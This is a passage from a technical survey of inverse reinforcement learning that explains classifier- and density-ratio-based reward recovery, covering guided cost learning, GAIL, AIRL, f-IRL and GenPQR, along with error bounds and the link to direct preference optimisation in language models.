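Srivastava and colleagues instead train one classifier to distinguish the expert, the baseline and all the auxiliary distributions at once. The log ratio is the difference between the classifier's expert and baseline logits. Samples from every distribution help train both logits, so the training data cover the regions where the observer needs the ratio, provided the auxiliary distributions overlap with both the expert and the baseline.

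### Continuous paths

Later methods increase the number of intermediate steps to infinity. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) explains how the sum of log ratios then becomes an integral along a path of distributions p_t that starts at the baseline (t = 0) and ends at the expert (t = 1):

log [p_E(x)/p_b(x)] = ∫₀¹ ∂_t log p_t(x) dt

A neural network learns the integrand, called the *time score*. In the example with means 10 apart, moving the mean steadily from 10 to 0 gives a time score of 100(1−t) at x = 0, which integrates to the correct 50.

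In theory any smooth path gives the same answer, but in practice the choice of path affects accuracy. *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) traces this to the variance of the time score along the path, which the usual training objectives leave out, and learns a path that keeps it small. Computing the integral also requires evaluating the network many times for each x. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) writes the time score as a weighted sum of functions of t with known integrals, so one evaluation is enough. On tabular data this was up to 68 times faster than methods that needed 75 evaluations, with competitive accuracy. The paper tests the method on density estimation, information measures and the detection of unusual images, but not on inferring rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning, *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models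 Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses an ordinary binary classifier.

If the expert takes an action that the baseline never takes, the ratio is infinite there, and a better path, more data or a better classifier won't make it finite. *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) adds noise so that distributions with almost no shared support overlap along the path. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* points out that this gives the ratio of the smoothed distributions, not the original ones. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) still reports numerical instability when overlap is limited, particularly in high dimensions.

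Another remedy is to change the baseline. Yue and colleagues compare the expert's data with a pool that includes them, so the pool covers everything the expert does. If expert data make up a tenth of the pool, the ratio cannot exceed 10, nor the log ratio 2.30. This makes the estimate stable, but actions that only the expert takes all score 2.30, however strongly the expert prefers some of them to others.

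## Learning the reward and the baseline together

To fit a MaxEnt reward, an observer compares the expert's average features with the model's. The model's averages depend on the normaliser Z, a sum over every possible trajectory. Ziebart and colleagues computed Z by working backwards from the destination, which requires a manageable number of junctions and known transition probabilities. A robot arm meets neither condition, because its joint angles vary continuously and nobody can specify exactly what happens when a gripper touches a plate. Even when the forward problem can be solved exactly, the observer has to solve it again after every change to the reward.

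We can reduce computation by estimating Z from samples and training the policy that generates them alongside the reward. The same policy can then serve as the baseline in a classifier.

### Estimating Z from samples

*Importance sampling* estimates a sum over all trajectories from a few of them. The observer draws trajectories from a sampler with known probabilities q(τ) and averages

exp(R(τ)) / q(τ)

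Each trajectory turns up with frequency q(τ), and dividing by q(τ) cancels this, so the average approaches Z as the samples accumulate. Suppose the river road, the high street and the hill road have rewards of 0, −1 and −2, which makes Z about 1.50. Three samplers give these values for a single trip:

| Sampler | River road | High street | Hill road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each route equally often | 3.00 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
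| Hill road 98%, others 1% each | 100 | 36.8 | 0.14 |
| In proportion to exp(R) | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The estimates from all three samplers average 1.50 in the long run. With the second sampler, though, there is an 82 percent chance that ten trips in a row take the hill road, which gives an estimate of 0.14. The third sampler gives the exact answer from one trip, but it is the MaxEnt policy for the current reward, which takes more computation than the observer can do.

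Boularias and colleagues chose their sampler in advance and kept it. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, instead train the sampler towards the ideal one while they learn the reward. (They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current controller on the robot and collect a few trajectories.
2. Add them to the samples from earlier rounds and adjust the reward, weighting each sample by exp(R(τ))/q(τ).
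3. Improve the controller a little on the new reward plus entropy, while limiting its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the previous controller.

Because the importance weights correct for an imperfect sampler, a few steps of reinforcement learning per round can be enough, as Gleave and Toyer point out. Older methods solved the whole forward problem for each reward update, whereas guided cost learning updates the reward during an ordinary run of policy training.

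The method needs some additions to work. If a small batch contains no demonstrations, the reward of the demonstrated trajectories can rise without limit, because nothing in the estimate of Z offsets it. Finn and colleagues report that this happens often, so they add demonstrations to the samples and approximate the demonstrations' unknown density with a normal distribution. They also penalise rewards that change abruptly along a trajectory, and rewards that fail to rise steadily during a demonstration. The second penalty makes sense only for tasks that consist of reaching a goal.

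They tested the method on a PR2 robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. The robot had to place a plate in a dish rack and pour almonds into a cup that it located by camera. A cost function written by hand for the first task had produced such aggressive movements that the robot cracked a plate. The table shows success rates with a neural-network reward:

| Task | Relative-entropy IRL | Controller trained with the reward | New controller trained on the finished reward |
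|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

Relative-entropy IRL, the method of Boularias and colleagues, uses a fixed sampler. Adapting the sampler clearly helped, but for pouring, the final reward was much less useful than the controller trained alongside it. Finn and colleagues conclude that on complex tasks the learned reward explains the demonstrations only locally. They also conclude that an engineer can keep the controller and discard the reward, which does not help an observer who wanted the reward.

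### A discriminator that knows the learner's density

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of two models trained against each other. A generator produces samples, such as images, and a discriminator estimates the probability D that a sample is real. The generator learns to raise D on its own samples, and training ideally ends when the discriminator can no longer distinguish generated samples from real ones.

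Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that guided cost learning is a GAN of a special kind. The expert's trajectories are the real samples and the sampler is the generator. Most image generators cannot report how probable their own samples are, but a policy can, so the discriminator does not have to learn that part:

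D(τ) = [exp(R(τ))/Z] / [exp(R(τ))/Z + q(τ)]

Its logit is R(τ) − log Z − log q(τ), where R is a neural network and log Z is a single trainable number. With equal sample sizes, the best possible logit is log p_E(τ) − log q(τ). The log q terms cancel, which leaves

R(τ) − log Z = log p_E(τ)

This is the MaxEnt identity again, and it holds regardless of the sampler. Finn, Christiano and colleagues suggest that this independence may make training more stable.

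The proof of equivalence compares the two methods' updates:

- The log loss is lowest with respect to log Z when D averages one half over an equal mixture of expert and generated trajectories. Rearranging that condition gives the importance-sampling estimate of Z, with the mixture as the sampler.
- With that Z, the gradient for the reward is the expert's average slope minus a weighted average over the mixture. The weights are the same as in guided cost learning.
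- If the generator maximises log D − log(1 − D), which equals R(τ) − log Z − log q(τ), it maximises reward plus entropy, because log Z is fixed while the generator learns.

A policy with a known density could also learn by behaviour cloning, which maximises the probability of the demonstrations directly. Finn, Christiano and colleagues give two reasons to prefer adversarial training. A cloned policy's small mistakes take it into states that the demonstrations never reached, where it makes larger ones. And a policy too simple to represent all the expert's behaviour spreads its probability across all the demonstrated behaviours and the gaps between them. If the expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, a cloned policy that can only produce one bell curve of directions centres it on the obstacle. A policy trained adversarially tends to pick one side.

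### Why generative adversarial imitation learning leaves no reward

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in 2016. It uses an ordinary discriminator on states and actions, without filling in the policy's density. This makes no difference to the imitation, but it removes the reward. Take the driver who splits mornings 60, 30 and 10 percent, and a learner that begins by choosing routes evenly and ends by copying the driver:

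| Route | Ordinary logit at the start | Ordinary logit at the end | Logit plus log q, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| River road | 0.588 | 0 | −0.511 |
| High street | −0.105 | 0 | −1.204 |
| Hill road | −1.204 | 0 | −2.303 |

An ordinary discriminator measures how the expert differs from the learner. Once the learner matches the expert, D is 1/2 everywhere and the logit is zero. For this reason, Fu and colleagues consider GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward. A new agent trained on it would learn nothing about the expert. With the reward −log(1 − D), the agent would still receive 0.69 per step for staying alive, as the Hopper robot did with an untrained discriminator.

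*Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes that Ho and Ermon explicitly proposed to avoid recovering a reward and did not analyse the one that was learned. Saving a discriminator from halfway through training would not help much either, since it would reflect the mistakes the learner was making at that moment.

### From trajectories to single steps

The GAN with the filled-in density keeps the reward in theory, but its inventors did not test it. Fu and colleagues did, on four simulated control tasks with 50 demonstrations each, and compared it with GAIL and their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL):

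| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory discriminator | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

The whole-trajectory discriminator was ineffective on every task except Pendulum, the simplest. On Swimmer it scored about the same as a random policy (−11.5). Fu and colleagues found that it overfits easily and gives the policy a poor learning signal. Each whole trajectory counts as one example, so 50 demonstrations provide only 50 examples of expert behaviour, and long trajectories are easy to tell apart even when each step differs only slightly.

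AIRL therefore classifies single steps:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / [exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)]

The learner uses the logit, f(s,a) − log π(a|s), as its reward, where π is the learner's policy and f is a neural network. Summed over a trajectory, this reward is the total of f plus the learner's entropy bonus, so the learner solves a MaxEnt problem with f as the reward.

If training converges, the learner's policy equals the expert's and D is 1/2 everywhere, as in GAIL. But now D = 1/2 means that exp f(s,a) = π(a|s), so

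f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The difference Q − V is the *advantage*, the value of an action minus the soft value of the state. AIRL in this form thus recovers the log probability of the expert's actions. As the two-state example showed, this reward transfers no better than behaviour cloning.

### Splitting the reward from the shaping

To get a reward that transfers, Fu and colleagues divide f into two networks:

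f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The network g is the reward and takes only the current state as input. The network h accounts for the potential shaping. In a deterministic environment, an expert with a state-only reward has log π_E(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), which has the same form as f. Under the graph condition discussed earlier, g must equal r and h must equal V, each up to a constant. In the two-state example, f converges to log 0.8 and log 0.2, and g and h are both 1.54 higher in B than in A.

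Uchibe's LogReg-IRL uses nearly the same decomposition, but with a fixed baseline, on which its reward depends. AIRL's baseline is the learner, and the log π term removes the learner's policy from the result. The complete algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect trajectories.
2. Train g and h by logistic regression to tell the expert's transitions from the learner's.
3. Compute the reward log D − log(1 − D) for each of the learner's transitions.
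4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning method.

After the last round, the observer keeps g and discards h.

More generally, Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the state and the graph condition holds, any state-only reward that gives the right policy in one environment gives it under all transition probabilities. Conversely, a reward that works under all of them must be state-only.

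### The shifted maze and the disabled ant

The first test of transfer used random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where the agent earned a reward of 1 for any action taken in one particular state. AIRL recovered the true reward when its reward network took only the state as input, and the advantage when the network also took the action. Fu and colleagues then replaced the transition probabilities and trained new agents on each learned reward. Agents trained on the state-only reward behaved optimally, while those trained on the other did only marginally better than acting at random.

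In the second experiment, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. It had to pass a wall on the left during training and on the right during testing. State-only AIRL was the one method that reached the goal consistently. With action-dependent rewards or the policy copied by GAIL, the point took the old path, which was now blocked.

The third test changed the body instead of the surroundings. The demonstrations came from a four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, and the test ant had two front legs shrunk and disabled:

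| Agent for the disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| Trained on the state-only AIRL reward | 130.3 |
| Trained on the whole-trajectory discriminator's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAIL policy from the intact ant | −58.8 |

The ant trained on the AIRL reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, although the intact ant had run sideways. The reward had therefore captured something about the goal that did not depend on the original gait. But it was still far from the true reward, since the ant trained on it scored about halfway between the transferred policy and the agent trained on the true reward.

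Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the environment stays the same between training and testing. In the earlier comparison on Half-Cheetah, state-only AIRL scored about half as much as the unrestricted version. In the maze and ant tasks, the reward g was also linear in its inputs, while h was a two-layer network. A linear reward has less room to overfit, so the results do not establish that a large reward network would transfer as well.

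### What the recovery theorem assumes

The theorem behind the split requires a deterministic environment, a true reward that depends only on the state, and the graph condition. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the usual benchmarks, such as Atari games and tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, satisfy the graph condition. It is easy to violate. For example, a grid world where every move leads to a neighbouring square violates the condition for the same reason as the delivery driver example, unless the agent can also stay put.

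In random environments, the split form may be unable to represent the advantage. Suppose one action leads from A to B nine times in ten and another does so one time in ten. Whenever either action leads to B, g(A) + γh(B) − h(A) has the same value, even if the expert strongly prefers the first action. Fu and colleagues treat f in such cases as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

The theorem also describes only the global optimum, which training is not guaranteed to reach. Gleave and Toyer show that the discriminator's gradient matches the MaxEnt gradient if f is already the soft advantage of some reward, the policy is optimal for that reward, and the environment is deterministic and undiscounted. During training f need not be an advantage, and practitioners routinely use AIRL with discounting. Gleave and Toyer regard their result as an intuition for why AIRL often works, and expect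 an algorithm derived directly from causal entropy to be more stable. AIRL as they describe it also leaves out the absorbing state, so it cannot learn a reward for having finished.

### A second classifier for the states

Before convergence, the learner visits different states from the expert, so the best f contains both log π_E(a|s) and the state term from earlier, log [d_E(s)/d_π(s)], where d_π(s) is the share of time the learner spends in state s. In the two-state example, a perfect classifier against a random learner makes g 2.93 higher in B than in A, but the correct difference is 1.54. The excess of log 4 ≈ 1.39 shrinks to zero only as the learner's visits approach the expert's.

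*Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* describes entropy-regularized imitation learning (ERIL), which keeps this term out of the reward by using the two classifiers of LogReg-IRL, one for states and one for transitions.

ERIL also makes a more general assumption about the expert, who maximises

r(s) + (1/κ) · entropy − (1/η) · divergence from the learner's policy

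This reduces to AIRL if the divergence penalty and the state classifier are removed, and to LogReg-IRL with the learner as the baseline if the entropy term is removed. The second case has the same weakness as GAIL. When the learner matches the expert, the log ratio is zero and the second classifier requires r(s) + γV(s') − V(s) = 0, so the reward is only shaping. With the entropy term, r(s) must instead account for (1/κ) log π_E(a|s), so the reward keeps information about the expert. The MuJoCo experiments used κ = 1 and η = 10, which is close to AIRL.

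Reward learning and policy learning share the value function V, so each improves the other's starting point. On six MuJoCo tasks, ERIL needed fewer interactions with the environment than five other imitation methods, including GAIL and behaviour cloning. In a reaching task with a robot arm and a camera, the second classifier was vital when the learner started from different positions than the expert. These experiments test imitation. Unlike the disabled-ant experiment, they do not test whether a new agent could learn from the recovered reward in a changed environment.

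### Rewards that fail when training restarts

A learner that resembles the expert makes a good baseline for a classifier, because the two distributions overlap. But it also stops producing bad behaviour, so the classifier no longer gets examples of it. Fu and colleagues observe that the reward can "forget" the signal it gave to an earlier policy. This matters for a new agent, which starts with clumsy movements, where the final reward is least reliable. Fu and colleagues keep the learner's samples from the previous 20 rounds as negative examples, which they say mitigates the problem only somewhat. The same weakness would explain why guided cost learning's finished reward for pouring almonds worked so much less often than its controller.

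In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) make this their main objection to adversarial methods. They wanted a *stationary* reward, which a new agent could train on from scratch and end up behaving like the expert. Their own version of AIRL did badly even before that test. With one expert trajectory, it reached 19 percent of the expert's score on Half-Cheetah and at most 1 percent on Hopper, Walker and Ant, "even after tremendous tuning", and more demonstrations did not help. They replaced the original reinforcement learning algorithm with a newer one, soft actor-critic, so this was not an exact replication, but the result suggests that AIRL's success depends on implementation details.

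Their method, f-IRL, also uses a classifier to compare the expert's states with the learner's, but not as the reward. In each round it trains a MaxEnt policy on the current reward r(s), estimates the ratio ρ_E(s)/ρ(s) of the expert's visit frequencies to the policy's, and changes the reward's parameters in proportion to

covariance of [Σ ρ_E(s_t)/ρ(s_t)] and [Σ slope of r(s_t)]

over the policy's trajectories. (This is the version for the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the expert's visits from the policy's; other divergences replace the ratio with another function of it.) The update raises the reward of states on trajectories that pass through places the expert visits more often than the learner. When the visits match, the ratio is 1 everywhere, the first sum is the same for every trajectory and the covariance is zero. The reward then stops changing, but it does not disappear as GAIL's does.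 Because r depends only on the state, f-IRL needs no separate shaping network, though its guarantee of transfer rests on the same theorem as AIRL's.

An observer can also specify the expert's state density directly, without demonstrations. For one of the divergences, the density doesn't have to be normalised, since a constant factor drops out of the covariance. Ni and colleagues tried this in a square room with a uniform target density. The log of that density is the same everywhere, but the recovered reward rose with distance from the agent's starting corner, because an agent needs more incentive to reach places farther away. The log density of states is therefore a poor substitute for a reward, even when the observer knows the density exactly.

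New agents trained from scratch on f-IRL's rewards scored between 82 and 102 percent of the expert's return on Ant, Hopper, Walker and Half-Cheetah. Those trained on rewards from ordinary MaxEnt IRL, with a state-only neural-network reward, scored 79 to 96 percent. On the disabled ant, f-IRL scored 141.1 and MaxEnt IRL 145.5, compared with Fu and colleagues' 130.3 for AIRL. All three scores are less than half of what the true reward achieves. Because they are so close, and MaxEnt IRL uses no discriminator, the transfer seems to come mainly from restricting the reward to states. (*f-IRL* lists −29.9 for the transferred GAIL policy in this comparison, but that is Fu and colleagues' figure for the maze; their figure for the ant is −58.8.)

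Adversarial training has since gained a statistical justification. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 result about adversarial estimation with a logistic discriminator, which classifies data as real or simulated. With enough data, this is equivalent to the *method of simulated moments* with optimal weights, which adjusts a model until its simulated averages match the observed ones and gives the most weight to the most informative averages. On this view, training the discriminator determines which features of behaviour to match, which would explain why adversarial methods cope with high-dimensional problems whose features nobody has listed. Choosing the averages well makes an estimate more precise, but it cannot separate two rewards that produce the same behaviour. To separate them, AIRL still relies on its state-only reward and on the graph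 condition.

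## Recovering a reward by classification and regression

If AIRL's training converges, the discriminator's score f equals log π_E(a|s). When the demonstrations include the expert's actions, an observer can estimate the same quantity by training an ordinary classifier to predict the action from the state. This needs neither a simulator nor a learner. The observer still has to turn log π_E into a reward, and by the identification theorem every reward that fits has the form

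r(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

for some function v of the state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* selects one of these rewards with an explicit assumption, called a *normalisation*, and then finds v by regression. The method's name is GenPQR, short for "generalized policy-to-Q-to-reward".

### Fixing the average reward in each state

Choose a reference policy μ, and suppose that its average immediate reward in each state s is a known number g(s). Averaging the formula above over the actions of μ gives

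g(s) = Σ μ(a|s) log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γE_μ[v(s')]

where E_μ averages over the next state when μ picks the action. Rearranging,

v(s) = g(s) − Σ μ(a|s) log π_E(a|s) + γE_μ[v(s')]

This equation is linear in v and has the same form as the equation for the value of following μ forever, with g(s) − Σ μ log π_E as the reward at each step. For γ below 1, it has exactly one bounded solution, so the assumption about μ and g determines the reward uniquely.

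In the simplest case, the reference policy μ always takes one *anchor action* whose reward the observer knows. Economists often anchor the option of doing nothing and set its reward to zero. μ can also give every action equal weight, with g set to zero, so that the rewards in each state sum to zero. If μ is the expert's own policy, −Σ π_E log π_E is the expert's entropy, and the equation defines the expert's soft value. This choice requires knowing the expert's average reward in each state, which might come from separate records of outcomes.

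### Four normalisations of one policy

In the two-state example, γ is 0.9 and the expert has an 80 percent chance of picking the action that leads to B. If "stay" has a reward of zero in both states, then v(A) = −log 0.2 + 0.9v(A), which gives v(A) = 16.09. The same calculation with log 0.8 gives v(B) = 2.23. Switching from A then has a reward of log 0.8 + 16.09 − 0.9 · 2.23 = 13.86, and switching from B has a reward of −13.86.

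The reward is large because an expert who stays in A can still switch on the next step, so waiting reduces it by only a tenth. To make switching four times as likely as staying, that tenth has to equal log 4 ≈ 1.39.

Other assumptions give very different rewards for the same policy. The last column shows how much time a new agent trained on each reward spends in B after the two actions swap effects:

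| Assumption | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch | Time in B after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay" pays zero | 0 | 13.86 | 0 | −13.86 | almost 0% |
| The two actions average zero | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 20% |
| "Switch" pays zero | −0.73 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 48% |
| Reward depends only on the state, with zero in A | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 80% |

All four rewards reproduce the expert's policy exactly, so the normalisation, not the data, determines which one is recovered. Kang calls the anchor assumption "a normalization, not a restriction" because it does not limit which policies the model can describe. However, predictions for a changed environment depend on whether the assumption is true. Suppose the state-only reward is correct, so that "stay" has a reward of 1.54 in B. An observer who sets g(B) to 1.54 recovers that reward exactly, but one who sets it to zero underestimates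 v(B) by 15.4 and infers a reward of 13.86 for a switch whose true reward is zero.

The choice of normalisation does not affect comparisons between policies if the environment and discount factor stay the same. The GenPQR paper proves that the difference in value between any two policies is then the same under every reward in the family. For example, an agent in A that moves to B and stays there earns 13.86 more than one that stays in A, under all four rewards in the table and under plain log π_E.

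### Choice probabilities in economics

Economists worked out the anchor version decades ago. In his 1987 model of bus-engine replacement, Rust re-solved the soft Bellman equations for every candidate reward and looked for the one that made the observed decisions most probable. Kang explains that on a fixed grid, the computation needed for each solution grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

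Hotz and Miller (1993) started from the choice probabilities instead. For a MaxEnt expert, log π_E(a|s) − log π_E(a'|s) equals Q(s,a) − Q(s,a'), so the observed choices give the differences in value between actions. Only the value of the anchor action is missing. Kang describes how to find it by simulating an agent that takes the anchor action at every step from a given state, and adding up the discounted values of −log π_E for that action. An agent that stays in A forever collects 1.61 per step, with a discounted sum of 16.09, as found above.

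Simulation requires a model of the transitions, and estimating one takes a lot of data when there are many state variables. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019) replaced the model with regressions on recorded transitions. *Deep PQR* (2020) did the same with neural networks, using AIRL to estimate the expert's policy. These anchor-based regressions can use only the transitions in which the expert took the anchor action.

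### A few regressions

GenPQR avoids this waste by learning a function Q(s,a) that takes the action as an input. This Q is the value of taking action a and then following μ, when the reward is log π_E − g. It determines v, because v(s) = −Σ μ(a|s) Q(s,a). The procedure is:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
2. Set Q to zero everywhere.
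3. For every recorded transition, compute the target log π_E(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ μ(a'|s') Q(s',a'), and fit a new Q to the targets by regression.
4. Repeat step 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Return r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ μ(a'|s) Q(s,a') + g(s).

Each round accounts for one more future step and, if the regressions are exact, multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. The neural-network experiments with GenPQR used eight rounds at γ = 0.9, so up to 43 percent of the initial error can remain. In the two-state example with "stay" anchored, the recovered reward for switching from A would be 7.9 after eight rounds instead of 13.86.

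A constant error in v does less damage. If v is too high by C in every state, the recovered reward is too high by only (1−γ)C per step. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the related point that such a shift barely affects how well a value function satisfies its equation when γ is close to 1, and does not affect the policy.

Repeated regressions can also diverge. Kang gives an example with two states, in which the first leads to the second and the second leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so the true values are zero. The regression model has one parameter, which forces the second state's value to be twice the first's. With γ = 0.99 and 99 percent of the data from the first state, each regression multiplies the estimate by 1.94. GenPQR's guarantee therefore includes a penalty for targets that the regression model cannot represent. It also requires the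 demonstrations to cover the states that μ would reach.

### Tests with a known anchor

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares GenPQR with Deep PQR in a simulated environment with five state variables and five actions. Both methods received the same policy estimate. The table shows the mean squared error of the recovered reward, averaged over 100 runs:

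| Demonstrations (10 steps each) | Share of anchor actions | Deep PQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The gap between Deep PQR and GenPQR is widest when anchor actions are scarce. With 2,500 demonstrations and 40 possible actions, the expert took the anchor action only about 800 times, and Deep PQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

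In a separate comparison with 1,000 demonstrations, GenPQR had an error of 0.37 when a plain classifier estimated the policy and 0.63 when AIRL estimated it. Using log π_E as the reward gave an error of 3.40. AIRL's state-only reward had an error of 2.17 and no correlation with the true reward, which depended on the action. The comparison favours GenPQR partly by design, because the anchor action's true reward was zero in this environment, as GenPQR assumes. It does not test what happens when that assumption is wrong.

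Another experiment estimated g from data instead of assuming it. One dataset recorded states and actions without rewards, and the other recorded states and outcomes without actions. With 20 actions and 5,000 trajectories of outcomes, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with the anchor at zero. With the exact policy and g, the error would still have been 0.10, so part of it comes from the regressions.

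### How many demonstrations are enough?

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study a similar two-step method with a different normalisation. They choose the reward that has the smallest mean square over the expert's states and actions among all those that fit the policy. In the two-state example, this reward is −1.16 for staying in A, −0.40 for switching in A, 0.29 for staying in B and −0.48 for switching in B. An agent trained on it would spend 46 percent of its time in B after the swap, so this normalisation is another convention and does not reveal the true reward.

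Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse MaxEnt IRL fitted by matching average features, which requires solving the forward problem. The three guarantees differ in what they assume and in what they bound:

| | GenPQR | Smallest-square reward | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | n transitions | One run of N steps | n independent runs of fixed length |
| Main assumptions | Correct normalisation; every action has some minimum probability; good coverage | Known temperature; a minimum action probability; the run soon forgets its start | Reward is a weighted sum of d known features; every change of weights affects behaviour |
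| Error bounded | Mean squared error of the reward over the expert's behaviour | The same, for the smallest-square reward | Squared error of the weights, scaled by their effect on behaviour |
| Rate for models of fixed size | 1/n | 1/N | αd/n without randomness in the transitions |

The first two rates leave out logarithmic factors and the error of models that cannot represent the truth.

Belomestny and colleagues obtain their 1/N rate when the observer can compute the second step exactly, which requires knowing the transition probabilities. In that case, the step doesn't amplify errors in the policy. They also give a version that learns from a second, independent run, but one term in its error bound contains the factor 1/(1−γ)⁴, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.9.

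If the observer knows only that the expert's Q is smooth, the squared error falls more slowly, as N^(−2m/(2m+d)), where d is the number of state variables and m is roughly the number of bounded derivatives. With m = 2, reducing the squared error tenfold takes 100 times as much data for four state variables and a million times as much for 20. Belomestny and colleagues prove a *minimax lower bound* with the same exponent, so no estimator can achieve a faster rate in the worst case. The bound holds even if the observer already knows the function v, so the slow rate comes from estimating the policy, not from separating reward from value.

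Earlier guarantees for feature matching only showed the excess Kullback-Leibler divergence from the expert's trajectories falling as 1/√n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour improve this to 1/n once n is large enough. For the commuter whose weight per minute was −0.167, the standard error of that weight is about 0.03 after 100 trips and half that after 400.

Their lower bound shows that αd/n is, up to logarithmic factors, the best possible rate when transitions are deterministic. With random transitions the error can be larger, and they leave open whether any practical algorithm achieves the best rate. They also note that behaviour cloning has the same rate when d parameters describe the policy's log probabilities. Classification is therefore the better starting point when the policy is simple to describe, while feature matching is better when the reward is simple to describe.

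### Errors from rare actions

Suppose the expert visits a state n times and takes some action there with probability p. The observed frequency has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). A small error in p changes log p by that error divided by p, so the standard error of the log probability is about √((1−p)/(np)). For 1,000 visits:

| Probability of the action | Expected number of times taken | Standard error of its log probability |
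|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 0.016 |
| 20% | 200 | 0.063 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.31 |
| 0.1% | 1 | about 1 |

In the last row, there is a 37 percent chance that the expert never takes the action, in which case the estimated log probability is minus infinity. The GenPQR experiments avoid this by keeping all estimated probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. The lower limit also gives every action rarer than 1 percent the same estimated probability, which raises the log probability of a one-in-a-thousand action by 2.3.

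Any error in the estimated log probability of a rare action carries over in full to that action's reward. If the action is the anchor, the error also affects v and the rewards of other actions, because the equation for v sums the anchor's log probabilities over all later steps. In the two-state example, 1,000 visits to A give a standard error of 0.063 for the log probability of "stay", which becomes 0.63 in v(A) and about the same in the reward for switching from A. μ should therefore favour actions that the expert takes often.

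GenPQR's theoretical bound on the squared error contains the factor 1/p, where p is now the probability of the least likely action, so it is weakest for experts who almost always choose the same way. In the bound of Belomestny and colleagues, the corresponding factor grows only with powers of log(1/p). Both bounds weight errors by how often the expert takes each action, so errors on rare actions count for little. In the table above, a rare action's squared error multiplied by its probability is about 1/n, however rare the action is.

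A new agent trained on the reward chooses actions with different frequencies from the expert's. If the observer has overestimated the reward of a rare action, the agent will take that action more often than the expert did, and the largest errors in the reward then influence its behaviour most.

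## Log-ratio rewards in language and diffusion models

Rare actions are hard to score because the observer has to estimate their probabilities from demonstrations. If the expert is a language model, the observer can compute those probabilities exactly, even for answers the model would almost never give. A language model generates one token at a time, and before each token it outputs a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer.

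Text generation also meets the conditions for recovering total reward from log probability, up to a constant. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) describes it as an MDP in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action is the next token. Each action appends its token to the text, so transitions are deterministic, and engineers usually train these models without discounting. For an answer y to a prompt x, log π(y|x) therefore equals the answer's total reward minus the soft value of the prompt.

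Restricting the reward to states made AIRL's rewards transfer, but it excludes no rewards for a language model. Each state is the text so far, so a reward for a token can be written as a reward for the text that ends with it. Log probability also depends on the exact wording. If a model has ten equally likely ways to phrase the same answer, each phrasing has a log probability 2.3 lower than the answer as a whole. A log ratio cancels this penalty if the baseline model divides its probability among the phrasings in the same way.

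### Direct preference optimisation

Engineers often train language models on comparisons, in which people read two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they first fit a reward model r(x,y) to the comparisons. They then train the language model π to maximise

average r(x,y) − α D(π‖π_ref)

where π_ref is a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The solution has the same form as in relative-entropy IRL, with the reference model as the baseline and a separate normaliser for each prompt:

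π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/α) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too long to compute. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which writes β for α, avoids it by solving for the reward:

r(x,y) = α log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + α log Z(x)

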